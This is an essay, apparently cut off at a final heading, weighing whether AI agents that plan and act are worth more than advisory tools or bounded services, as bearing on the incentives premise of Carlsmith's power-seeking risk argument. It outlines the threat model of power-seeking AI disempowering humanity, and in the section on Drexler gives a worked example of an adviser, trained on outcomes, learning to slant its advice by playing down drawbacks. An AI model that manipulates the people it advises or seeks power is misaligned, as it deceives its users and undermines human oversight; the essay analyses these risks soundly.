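# The economic usefulness of AI agents that plan and carry out complex tasks

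## What is an agentic planner, and what is claimed about its value?

An AI agent is a system that decides its own next steps toward an objective and acts on them through software or machines. Developers have built agents for research, software engineering, customer service and the control of robots. How much more these agents are worth than AI that only informs or advises matters commercially, and it also matters to a well-known argument about catastrophic risk. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), argues that people will probably have strong incentives to build AI systems that make and carry out plans, mainly because they would be so useful. Critics reply that advisory tools, narrow systems and workflows under human supervision can provide most of the value.

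Suppose an online shop delivers 12% of its parcels late, and its manager wants to halve that figure. Here are four ways of using AI to do it.

The manager could buy a forecasting model, trained on past shipments, that estimates how likely each parcel is to arrive late. The model does nothing else, and the manager decides whether to switch carrier, phone the customer or wait. The model is an example of narrow AI, which is AI built for one kind of task. It is also tool AI, which gives information, predictions or proposals and leaves every action to a person.

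Or the manager could paste the carriers' records into a chatbot and get a list of suggestions, such as moving the order cut-off from 4 p.m. to 2 p.m. or using a different carrier for rural addresses. The chatbot is still tool AI, because the manager has to make any changes. But it isn't narrow, because the same chatbot could also help with the shop's tax return.

A supervised, or "human-in-the-loop", workflow goes further. AI does some of the steps, and a person checks, approves or corrects them. The system might draft each day's dispatch schedule and the emails to carriers, but send nothing until the manager approves it.

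Finally, the shop could hand the whole job to an autonomous agent, which acts without a person approving its steps. The shop gives it a target, a budget and access to the order system, the carrier accounts and the email. The agent books a trial with a new carrier, watches the results for a week and cancels the trial if lateness goes up. A bounded service is a more limited AI system that delivers a specified result with limited time and resources and then stops. For example, it could produce next week's dispatch schedule within an hour.

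The same software can run as a supervised workflow or as an autonomous agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as something developers choose, separately from how capable the system is. In its example, a user asks for help understanding generative AI's economic impact in the United States. The model, tools and request stay fixed while the user's role changes, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. As operator, the user plans the work, and the system offers search terms and summaries. As consultant, the user can comment, ask for changes or pause the work, but the system draws up the plan and does the research. Two businesses could therefore run identical software at different levels of autonomy. More autonomy would save managers' time but let more mistakes go unnoticed.

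Usage in the field is looser than this. Lassiter and Bent (2026) report in *Defining AI Agents* that "AI agent" still has no widely accepted definition, and they compare OpenAI's with Anthropic's. OpenAI's emphasizes independence ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), while Anthropic's is based on a language model directing its own process and tool use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition, which would exclude a system if a manager approves every email it sends. The OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* generally reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents working over long periods. These definitions suit their purposes, but including autonomy in the meaning of "agent" makes it awkward to ask how much the autonomy adds.

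### Narrow or general, planning or not

People in this debate tend to conflate how general a system is with whether it plans. A narrow system does one kind of task, while a general system does many. A planning system chooses its actions by using a model of what they will cause. A self-driving car is narrow but plans, while a chatbot answering a question about customs forms is general but may only be continuing the text in the way its training made likely.

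*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores four systems from 0 to 5 on four properties, which gives a rough sense of how much a system's breadth can differ from its agency. One property, "efficacy", is how much a system can affect its surroundings, weighted by how consequential those surroundings are. An AI adviser that executes trades has more efficacy than one that only recommends them.

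| System | Generality | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The two researchers assigned these scores by judgement rather than measurement, and the language models are old. The car scores lower on generality than either language model but matches or beats both on everything else. The tool-using Claude has the same generality score as ChatGPT-3.5 and scores one step higher on each of the other three. No column measures planning itself. AlphaGo plans its moves but scores below ChatGPT-3.5 on goal complexity because its only goal is to win.

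Whether an AI is general and whether it plans are separate questions, so the same evidence can bear on them differently. A profitable fleet of self-driving cars would support the objection that narrow AI can do the job, but it would weaken the objection that AI can do the job without planning, because such cars plan. A popular general-purpose chatbot shows that people will pay for breadth, but that alone is not a reason to think they will pay for planning.

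### What counts as agentic planning

An agentic planner, in Carlsmith's wording, "makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives". It chooses its actions by using a model of the world to predict their effects. Carlsmith's main example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The shop's agent qualifies only if it somehow represents that an earlier cut-off gets parcels onto the evening lorry, and moves the cut-off for that reason.

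Carlsmith's definition is deliberately broad. It requires only that a system's workings be close enough to planning that an observer would predict its behaviour correctly by assuming that it plans. The system doesn't need an explicit objective function (a formula inside it that scores outcomes), and it needn't maximize anything in the economist's sense. Its goals can be complicated, short-term or different from one situation to the next. A system that plans only when given a task, and has no open-ended aims the rest of the time, still qualifies. So does one made up of many interacting parts, none of which plans by itself. The system needn't be able to learn on the job or modify itself.

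A system that can only answer questions may also qualify, if it plans what to look up and which lines of reasoning to follow. Carlsmith's term "planner" therefore overlaps with the everyday commercial term "agent" but doesn't mean the same thing. A shop that replaces its autonomous agent with a research chatbot, for example, may still be using a planner. This broad definition protects the argument from some easy counterexamples, but it also means that demand for a one-hour scheduling service that happens to plan is weak evidence of demand for the long-running, far-sighted systems that people worry about.

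A system can generate a plan without being an agentic planner. Carlsmith's example is a language model like GPT-3, OpenAI's text predictor from 2020, which receives the opening words of an excellent business plan and continues them. The model produces a plan, but it has done agentic planning only if it chose those words because of what they would bring about, and because that outcome served some objective of its own. Similarly, if the manager reads the chatbot's suggestions about late parcels, weighs the consequences and acts, the manager is the planner.

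Some systems are hard to classify. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, MuZero (a program that learns a model of a game in order to plan its moves) and, as he understands them, various self-driving cars as agentic planners. He excludes thermostats and forest fires. He leaves open whether AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, qualifies, because long and flexible strategies don't by themselves show that a system represents the long-term consequences of its moves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes newer reasoning models that write out intermediate steps and break a problem into smaller ones, and agents that combine such a model with memory, a browser and other tools. These seem much more like the traveller to San Francisco than GPT-3 did, and an agent that revises its steps as results come in is hard to describe as anything but a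 planner.

### Where the claim sits in Carlsmith's argument

The 2021 argument concerns systems that combine agentic planning with advanced capability and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. It has strategic awareness if its models of the world are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining and keeping power over people.

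Carlsmith sets out six premises about such systems. Each covers the period up to 2070 and is conditional on the ones before it. The labels below come from Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), and the percentages are Carlsmith's rough probabilities from 2021.

1. Possibility: building such systems becomes possible and affordable (65%).
2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
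3. Alignment Difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Power-Seeking: some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. Disempowerment: the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

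Multiplied together these come to about 5%, though Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10% by May 2022. The claim about usefulness lives in the second premise. Its weight in the sum is easy to work out: with the other numbers held fixed, cutting 80% to 20% would bring the total down to about 1.3%, and raising it to certainty would lift it only to 6.4%. (The other numbers wouldn't really stay fixed. Carlsmith notes that without strong incentives, a dangerous system is also less likely to look attractive to deploy.)

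Philosophers have mostly disputed the other five premises. Thorstad, who calls this a leading formulation of the argument and rejects it, mentions ways of resisting each of them but none for Incentives. That may be because Incentives is more a question for economics than for philosophy.

Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect that agentic planners will be developed. The main one is their usefulness. Many tasks that people want done seem to need planning and strategic awareness, or to go much better with them, because planning is such a general way of getting a chosen result in an unfamiliar setting. Second, even where a task doesn't need a planner, the cheapest way to automate it with the available techniques might be to train one general planner and adapt it to many jobs. Third, he thinks planning could arise as a by-product in a sophisticated system that developers had optimized hard for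 something else, such as predicting text.

Carlsmith uses the word "incentives" in a wide sense to cover all of this. In his example, if people will pay for tables and the cheapest wood is flammable, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if every customer would be just as happy with a fireproof one. So the second premise could be true even if the usefulness claim is false. But Carlsmith puts most weight on usefulness, and he writes that if these systems turned out not to be uniquely useful, it would be "a substantial source of comfort". The 20% probability he gives to the premise being false comes mainly from that possibility.

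### Three versions of the usefulness claim

How useful is useful enough? Carlsmith's own wording varies. In one place he expects planning and strategic awareness to be "either necessary or very helpful", while the remark about comfort depends on their being "uniquely useful". At least three different claims are in play:

- Necessity: valuable tasks can't be done without agentic planning.
- Lowest cost: they can be done without it, but a planner does them more cheaply than anything else.
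- Added value: a planner adds enough, over the best alternative, that someone will pay for it.

The shop shows that a planner can be worth buying even if it is neither necessary nor the lowest-cost option. Suppose, using invented figures, that late parcels cost the shop $5,000 a month. The forecasting model costs $500 a month, counting the manager's time, and saves $2,000, for a net gain of $1,500. The autonomous agent costs $1,200, counting its mistakes, and saves $3,000, for a net gain of $1,800. The shop can cut delays without the agent, and if saving $2,000 is enough, the forecasting model does it for $500. The manager still buys the agent because it saves another $1,000 for another $700. The forecasting model alone would provide five-sixths of the agent's net gain, so a critic who says that tools can capture most of the value would be right about this shop, even though it has an incentive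 to buy a planner.

So the added-value claim is enough on its own to establish the incentive. Either of the stronger claims would also establish it, provided the task is worth more than the planner costs.

The agent's advantage is small, though. If its mistakes cost another $400 a month, its net gain drops to $1,400 and the manager goes back to the forecasting model. The choice therefore depends heavily on reliability, the probability that a system completes a task acceptably without help, and on verification cost, the time and money needed to check whether an AI's work is acceptable. Break-even reliability is the level above which one way of doing a task costs less than another. Because reliability usually falls as tasks get longer, researchers also measure an AI's time horizon, the length of task it completes with a stated probability, often 50%, where length is how long the task takes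 a human expert.

Carlsmith's premise also specifies *strong* incentives, and $300 a month at one shop is not a strong incentive. The strength depends on how large the extra gain is, how many buyers get it, and whose costs count. The manager subtracts the cost of the agent's mistakes from the shop's gains, but losses to a carrier or a stranger may never appear in the shop's accounts, in which case they don't weaken the incentive.

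The three versions of the claim differ in how hard they are to refute. The claim that a planner is necessary for a job is false if another tool does that job as well. Testing the claim that a planner costs the least requires comparing full costs, including the hours people spend checking the work. Refuting the claim that planners add value would require showing that their extra gains are smaller than their extra costs for nearly every potential buyer.

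## Why might an AI that acts be worth more than one that advises?

An agent could be worth more than an adviser because it plans, or because it acts without waiting for someone to carry out its suggestions. A system can have one of these advantages without the other. For example, a chess program can plan moves for a person to make, and a thermostat acts without planning. Most of the evidence concerns only one of the advantages, so it matters which one an argument or trial addresses.

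### Planning when there is little room for trial and error

Carlsmith starts from the tasks people care about, such as selling a new product, running an experiment or pursuing a political goal. These usually mean acting in a complicated and partly new setting, with few attempts. Planning matters less when it's easy to try again. The online shop could try a 2 p.m. order cut-off for a week, then 3 p.m., and keep the better one without understanding why it worked better. It can't test a two-year exclusive contract with a carrier this way, so someone has to decide by predicting what signing would lead to, including how the carrier would cope in December and what its rivals would charge afterwards. Many smaller jobs, such as gathering information, dealing with stakeholders and allocating resources, seem to Carlsmith to have the same structure. He thinks an AI that couldn't choose actions by modelling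 their effects would be severely limited.

He makes a similar case for strategic awareness. An AI that negotiates with carriers does better if it understands what they want and what leverage the shop has. Strategy is largely about power, so buyers who want help with business, military or political strategy will want systems that know a lot about power.

The argument so far is for planning, and an adviser can plan too. Carlsmith thinks planning might improve an adviser's predictions. For example, a good adviser asked whether a carrier will cope in December might decide to check last December's records first, and switch to customer complaints if the records are patchy.

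A buyer could also get a planner by assembling parts that don't plan. In Carlsmith's example, a company automates a chief executive's long-term strategy with four systems. One predicts a plan's effect on earnings, a second generates plans that the first will score highly, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth splits the plan into sub-tasks. None of them is trying to raise the company's earnings, but together they do agentic planning. People could do some of these jobs, which would let them check the AI parts. Carlsmith expects pressure to replace those people as the AI parts get faster, but K. Eric Drexler, who proposed similar modular designs, disagrees.

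### Taking out the human step

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay since revised, argues for AIs that act. It is partly a reply to Holden Karnofsky's proposal to build advanced AI as tools. Its economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the remaining parts take up more of the total time.

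Suppose a job takes nine hours of work and one hour for a manager's approvals. An AI that does the work ten times faster finishes the job in 1.9 hours. One that is a hundred times faster takes 1.09 hours, and no AI can finish in less than an hour. Without the approvals, the second AI would finish in under six minutes. As the AI gets faster, the approvals take up a larger share of the total time. Branwen gives the example of high-frequency trading. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, a faster AI can at most double the speed.

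How much speed matters depends on the harm done by delay. A trading firm that waits an hour has lost the trade, while a shop manager can leave a dispatch schedule until after lunch. Even when speed doesn't matter, someone has to approve the AI's recommendations, and people get tired of doing that.

That seems to be what happened with the cooling of Google's data centres. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings to the operators. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned some new practices from it but found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. So the developers let the system act. Every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and picks the one with the lowest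 predicted use among those that satisfy its safety constraints. The local control system checks the instructions again before carrying them out. That makes 288 rounds of decisions a day, which would be a lot of work for an operator to carry out.

Energy savings, measured against efficiency before AI control, rose from 12% when direct control began to around 30% nine months later. Not all of this can be credited to acting, because Gamble and Gao give no matching figure for the advisory version and attribute the improvement over time to more data. They also restricted the controller to a narrower range of settings for safety, which probably reduced the savings somewhat. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) reports later savings of about 9% and 13% at two commercial sites. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that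 those trials compared the AI with conventional rule-based controllers, so they don't isolate the value of acting either.

A better test comes from household electricity. In *Information versus Automation and Implications for Dynamic Pricing*, Bollinger and Hartmann (2018) analysed data on 2,210 households from a summer 2011 experiment, in which a utility in the southern United States randomly assigned volunteers to different devices and prices. Some households could look up prices and their own usage on a website. Others also got an in-home display, and others a thermostat that could respond to price changes automatically, based on preferences the household had entered. At critical times the price rose to 46 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with a normal rate of 8.4 cents for the control group.

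Among households whose prices followed a fixed daily schedule except at critical times, those with only the website used 0.391 kilowatts less than the control group at those times. The display added just 0.087 kilowatts to that saving, while the thermostat added 0.773. Households with all the devices saved less than those with only the thermostat, and the researchers think this is probably because they overrode it more often. So people mostly didn't act on the information they had, and some apparently interfered with the thermostat, which acted automatically.

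Bollinger and Hartmann put the household's benefit from the thermostat at $27 for the summer and the cost at $250, so the household would need about nine years to break even. The utility could gain more than $800 over the device's life by delaying investment in new capacity. Someone other than the user may therefore have the incentive to automate. That incentive also depends on conditions changing often. Blonz (2025) cites evidence that smart thermostats may save no energy by themselves, though they do make households more responsive to changing prices.

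The thermostat trial offers only limited support for Carlsmith's premise, however, because the thermostat follows settings that the household chose and doesn't plan. The trial is good evidence that acting can be worth several times as much as informing, but it provides no evidence that buyers need a system that plans to get that value.

### Checking once instead of five times

A person in the loop also has to check work, and each check takes time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. The firm can also give the AI several consecutive steps, called a chain, and have a person check only the final output.

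Suppose a person spends time *t* instructing the AI and checking each attempt, and tries again until an attempt succeeds. If the AI gets a step right with probability *q*, a step checked on its own takes *t/q* of the person's time on average. A chain of five steps checked only at the end takes *t/q*⁵ on average, because all five steps must succeed in the same attempt.

Suppose the shop's dispatch planning has five steps: pull the delivery records, find the late routes, pick a carrier for each, draft the schedule and write to the carriers. If each attempt takes ten minutes of the manager's time, the expected totals are:

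| Success rate per step | Chance that all five steps succeed | Check every step | Check once at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 53 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 90% | 59% | 56 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 70% | 17% | 71 minutes | 59 minutes |
| 60% | 8% | 83 minutes | 129 minutes |

The single check saves time over checking every step whenever the AI gets each step right more than about 67% of the time. That threshold is surprisingly low because the calculation assumes that running the AI again costs nothing, the manager catches every failure, and checking all five steps together takes no longer than checking one. The last assumption seems the most doubtful. At 90% per step, the advantage disappears if the final check takes more than about 33 minutes. Demirer and colleagues note that chains would still save time if checking took slightly longer with each added step. An error that gets past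 the final check does a different kind of harm, which could outweigh all the minutes saved.

The model also implies that AI should sometimes do steps that people do better. In one of its examples, the middle step of three takes a person 6 units of time. AI succeeds at it only 30% of the time, so using AI for that step alone would take nearly 12 units, including checking. But the AI is reliable at the steps on either side, and giving it all three with one check takes 15.6 units, compared with 35.4 when each step goes to whoever does it in less time. A firm that tests AI one step at a time would miss this saving.

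*Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, argues that automating the first few tasks in a closely related group adds little, because workers still do some of those tasks themselves to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds more. Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) presents a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb that also supports automating tasks in bundles. In their model, however, partial automation can raise workers' incomes by making the remaining tasks more valuable.

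To see whether people use AI for consecutive tasks, Demirer and colleagues combined lists of the tasks in US occupations with data on what people use Anthropic's Claude for. The tasks that AI did were next to each other more often than chance would produce, but the average run was only 1.45 tasks long, and 1.16 in a separate set of documented business processes. Among similar occupations or activities, a task was about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be done by AI if the task beside it was. These are associations, and a language model supplied the order of the occupational tasks. The usage data, published in 2025, come from chatbot conversations, so they probably miss much of what agents do now.

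A chain needn't involve planning. A programmer could write a script that sends the same five prompts in the same order every morning, and it would save the manager just as much time. An agent that decides its own steps becomes more attractive when the steps vary from day to day and nobody can write the script in advance. Carlsmith's argument about unfamiliar settings applies to those cases.

### Acting in order to learn

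Branwen claims, more ambitiously, that agents will also be more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses what to observe, compute and try will learn and reason better.

An AI that acts can choose its own data, which can let it learn from far fewer examples. Suppose a carrier delivers parcels late if they weigh more than some cut-off between 0 and 10 kg, and an AI has to find the cut-off. If it learns from parcels of random weight, it will need about 200 of them, on average, to narrow the answer to a range of 100 grams. If it can choose the weights, it needs only seven. It starts with 5 kg, and if that parcel arrives on time, the cut-off must be higher, so it tries 7.5 kg and keeps halving the range. Narrowing the range to 10 grams takes about 2,000 random parcels but only ten chosen ones. In general, for an error of ε, the number of examples grows in proportion to 1/ε with random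 data and to log(1/ε) with chosen data. Branwen takes this result from research on active learning and describes it as a toy problem. Real parcels are late for many reasons, which makes the advantage smaller.

A tool could get the same benefit by asking the manager to send seven particular parcels, but this becomes impractical when learning takes thousands of attempts, each depending on the last. For example, a robot arm moving at random will almost never grip an object, so a record of random movements provides almost nothing to learn from. The arm has to try a movement, measure how close it came to gripping the object, and adjust.

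Branwen's other main example is AlphaGo. DeepMind first trained it to predict the next move in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, with winning as the reward. It could try a move, see where it led and adjust its play, which took it to positions that never occur in human games. Programs that learn only from human games can struggle against some very bad strategies, because people avoid them and the records don't show how to respond.

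However, AlphaGo did this acting during training. The finished program could play just as well by giving its moves to a person to carry out. The example supports letting AI act while it learns, preferably in a simulator where mistakes do no harm. The shop has no simulator of its carriers, so an agent there would have to learn on real customers' parcels.

An agent can also do anything a tool can do and more, because it can always choose not to act, an argument Branwen calls a trivial proof. Branwen acknowledges that this holds only if the agent has learned when not to act, and that building in all these choices is harder and can take much more computation in training. The buyer still bears the consequences when the agent misjudges when to refrain.

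### What happened to the predictions

For several years, the strongest systems developed in a way that no one would have expected from a strict reading of Branwen's essay. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a huge fixed collection of text, and the same method supplied most of GPT-4's abilities in 2023. Neither model chose its own data or tried things out in the world during that training. More data of the same kind helped language models enormously, although Branwen had written that if a tool's results were disappointing, more data "probably won't help that much" because it would be more of the same.

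In a later aside, Branwen notes how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only from text, and replies that imitation is a kind of reinforcement learning too. The essay also counts attention, the mechanism at the core of GPT-3 that gives some parts of the input more weight than others, as a form of action. Definitions this broad make the thesis nearly impossible to refute, but it then no longer supports the economic conclusion, because a network that gives one word more weight than another isn't an agent in any sense that matters to a buyer.

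Since late 2024 the evidence has moved in Branwen's favour. Leading developers now use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which they connect to search engines and other tools. These models spend longer on harder problems and decide what to look up, much as the essay proposed. Developers still begin with text prediction, so the models, like AlphaGo, first learn to imitate people and then learn by trying. This fits the essay's description of reinforcement learning as "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" but the least bad way to learn to control something complex.

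Companies also began selling agents in earnest. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book warning about the dangers of advanced AI, collects statements from 2025 in which OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI all promoted agents. These statements show where the companies expected to make money. They are evidence that the companies had an incentive to build agents, but not that customers were getting their money's worth.

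Carlsmith warned in 2021 against being too confident about which abilities a task needs. His impression was that claims of the form "humans do this task with that ability, so AI will need it too" have a poor track record. The self-driving cars of the time had little broad understanding of what was going on around them, though people might have expected driving to require it. It was also unclear whether the programs that wrote complex code or played StarCraft were planning at all, though people might have expected those tasks to take high-level planning. A naive version of the usefulness argument might also wrongly conclude that squirrels must plan in order to bury nuts for the winter.

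This caution is a stronger objection to the claim that planning is necessary than to the claim that planning adds value. In programming, for example, GPT-3 and its immediate successors could write a short function by continuing the text they were given. For changes that affect many files, developers have since built agents that read the existing code, decide what to edit, run the tests and try again when something breaks.

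## Could advisory tools and bounded services do the same work?

Critics of the usefulness claim can accept that planning and acting are valuable. They need only describe a safer system that would earn nearly as much. Several researchers have tried to do this since 2012. Some propose systems that don't act, and others propose systems without open-ended goals or long-range planning. Most of them wanted to make AI safer rather than more profitable, so they often say little about economic value.

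### Showing the plan instead of carrying it out

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised the idea of tool AI in 2011, according to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He explained it more fully in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on AI risk (Karnofsky, 2012). He complained that the institute simply assumed advanced AI would be an agent, and offered Google Maps as a different model. Google Maps scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best. The driver can follow that route, ignore it or change the settings.

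In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent differ by one instruction. Both use the available data to calculate which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then executes the action, while a tool reports it, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate the calculation from the execution in nearly all modern software, and could probably do the same with a general AI. Such a tool would still do the planning but leave the rest to a person, and he wrote that it would be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than an agent.

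Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that most software acts without human approval. A computer reallocates its memory without the user pressing a button, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and factory robots move without a worker approving each movement. He says that people notice the software that needs their input and forget the rest. Getting human advice usually takes too much effort or adds too little. But these examples are all small decisions that a machine makes many times and that engineers can test thoroughly beforehand, so they are poor evidence about whether a shop would let software sign a two-year contract with a carrier.

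Yudkowsky's other objection, that a person may not be able to tell whether the tool's plan is any good, applies to large decisions too. The full explanation for a move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people can't work out whether the protein will fold as predicted. They can approve a plan they don't understand, but then their approval does little to catch bad plans. Or they can insist on plans they understand, which may rule out the best ones.

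A laboratory could still make the protein and test it, but not every plan can be tested so easily. An advisory tool is least useful when the plan is hard to understand and there is only one chance to carry it out.

The proposal also has a problem because the two steps are so easy to separate. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion thread about the critique, one commenter points out that anyone with the technology for a general tool will also have the technology for a general agent, and that people already want agents. If the two differ by one instruction, a buyer who owns the tool can get the agent at almost no extra cost. Karnofsky himself suggested letting a tool collect data with less human review once experience in a field had shown that some review steps weren't needed. He also considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He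 answered that security measures should stop them, which addresses only safety. He claimed that a tool would be very useful, but he didn't argue that an agent would be no more useful.

### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes "Comprehensive AI Services", an alternative that can act. Developers build many systems that each do a bounded task, and combine them as needed. One service might translate contracts, another design circuits and another drive a lorry. Some services develop new services, so the range can keep growing until it covers everything people do. Services can be agents, provided their tasks are bounded. Drexler thinks the economy doesn't need a single self-modifying system that has all these abilities and pursues open-ended goals.

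Drexler's chapter on value starts from what buyers want, which is a service of a certain scope, quality and reliability that doesn't take too much time, money or effort. No single service needs every ability. Designing a spacecraft and caring for a patient require some of the same knowledge, but most of what each requires is useless for the other. Suppliers need a way to add abilities to meet new demands, and development services provide it. An all-purpose agent would have to combine the same abilities and the same development process in one system. Drexler argues that combining them adds nothing a buyer would pay for and makes it harder to test the parts separately, reuse them or have independent systems criticize one another's work.

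Carlsmith notes that much of Drexler's argument is against self-improving or unbounded agents, which Carlsmith's own premise doesn't require. Drexler's services include planners. In his main example, an engineering design service discusses what the client wants, turns it into a technical specification, generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores the results. If a similar service planned a warehouse for the shop and then ordered the shelving, Carlsmith would probably call it an agentic planner and Drexler would call it a bounded service, so both could be right about which systems people will buy.

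Branwen and Drexler do disagree about whether human involvement always slows the work. Branwen argued that as AI gets faster, any human step takes up a growing share of the total time. Drexler replies that only some human roles cause delay. Someone who participates in the work holds it up because the next step has to wait for them. But the work continues while someone guides it by setting objectives and assessing results, or monitors it for trouble and can intervene. AI research could therefore run at full speed under human guidance and monitoring. Drexler's chapter covers only basic research, such as better algorithms and training methods, which has no direct effect on the world. He expects many practical applications to need extensive human involvement, so his argument doesn't remove the delay caused by the shop's daily approvals.

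In a later chapter, Drexler expects competition to put AI in control where seconds count, as in missile defence and financial trading. But strategy plays out over months or years, so the quality of a decision matters more than its speed. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. People can decide in advance how the software should respond to emergencies, much as US nuclear strategy took decades to develop but provides for an immediate counterstrike. Suppose the shop's manager spends four hours each quarter choosing a carrier strategy, including what the software may do if a carrier fails at 3 a.m. A quarter has about 2,180 hours, so even if everything stopped while the manager decided, the delay would be under 0.2% of the quarter. Approving every rerouted parcel would cause far more delay.

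In some work, buyers are paying partly for a person's involvement. Designers have to find out what their clients want, and the law requires people to oversee clinical trials, however good the software is.

Leaving the choice to a person loses value when the person turns down good advice. Suppose a plan would earn the shop $10,000 if the manager adopted it. The manager adopts it half the time when the adviser describes it honestly, and 90% of the time when the adviser plays down the drawbacks. If developers train the adviser on the results it brings about, the honest description scores $5,000 on average and the slanted one scores $9,000, so the adviser learns to slant. Drexler would instead score the advice on what happens if the client follows it. Both descriptions then score $10,000, so training no longer rewards manipulation.

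That is a neat solution to the safety problem, but the shop still earns only $5,000 on average from a plan worth $10,000. If the plan is that good, an agent could capture the other $5,000 by carrying it out. Drexler also warns that competition may favour advisers who give appealing advice over those who give sound advice, so buyers might not get honest advice anyway.

### Ngo's objections and the arrival of language models

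In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2019) thought services might well replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs before anyone built a single superhuman system, but he doubted that they could keep up with unified agents after that. He argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, and that weak ones are hard to combine into something competitive.

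Bounded services may fall short partly because some work doesn't divide neatly. While writing a critique of Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, revise it along the way and draw on a lot of background knowledge. If one service understood the ideas and another wrote the essay, it isn't clear what the first would pass to the second. Developers could instead let the system learn its own division of labour, and in 2019 systems trained as a whole were already outperforming systems with stages that people had designed. But the parts of such a system may not do recognizable jobs that a person could check.

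Ngo also pointed out that people use the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need similar faculties, it is probably cheaper to build them once, in a system that can learn new tasks quickly. Unfamiliar jobs also require an overseer to choose and combine the services. It would need broad knowledge and might have to manage plans over long periods, so it would look a lot like the agent Drexler hoped to avoid. Drexler could also build the overseer out of bounded services, in which case he and Ngo disagree about how well it would compete.

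By 2023 Drexler had acknowledged that he had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, whereas a single language model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. That weakened the argument that an all-purpose agent would be harder to build than a set of services, though Drexler didn't think it decisive. General agents also looked easier to build than they had in 2019. Drexler still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful, unified agents were more valuable, though he expected people to build them anyway. He also observed that developers were adapting general models to particular roles through further training and instructions.

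Ngo seems to have been right about how developers would build the technology, and Drexler about at least one way they would sell it. A coding agent that fixes one fault and then stops is a bounded service, but it also runs on a general model, and it is a planner if it chooses its edits by predicting their effects. Its sales would support all three writers' views, so they are weak evidence for deciding who is right. Better evidence would be whether buyers go on to pay for longer jobs, broader objectives and less supervision.

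### How far ahead is it worth planning?

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman think the world is so hard to predict far ahead that skill at short tasks will be more valuable than skill at long-range strategy. If so, a company whose managers use AI for short tasks could compete with one run by an AI that plans years ahead. They present this as more likely true than false.

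This could happen because small errors grow rapidly in some systems, such as the weather. Suppose an error in forecasting demand doubles every month. Forecasting one month further without making the forecast worse then requires starting data that is twice as accurate. Data ten times more accurate adds only about 3.3 months, because 2 to the power of 3.3 is about 10, and data a hundred times more accurate adds about 6.6 months.

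Some valuable things are more predictable than the weather. Money, customers and technical knowledge can accumulate, and technology and economic output have grown over long periods despite many surprises. A company can tell that cash and a good distribution network will probably be useful in 2030 without knowing what will happen by then. Long-range planning can be worthwhile if it largely means building up resources that help in many possible futures. This kind of planning also worries people like Carlsmith, because power is useful in many possible futures too.

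Even if Barak and Edelman are right, buyers may still want agents that plan. An agent can plan a week ahead, see what happens and plan again, and Carlsmith's definition allows for short-term goals. The difficulty of prediction makes planning years ahead less valuable, which weakens the incentive to build systems that scheme over years, but it has much less effect on the value of an agent that gets next week's parcels out on time.

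### A scientist that doesn't act, and a wider meaning of "tool"

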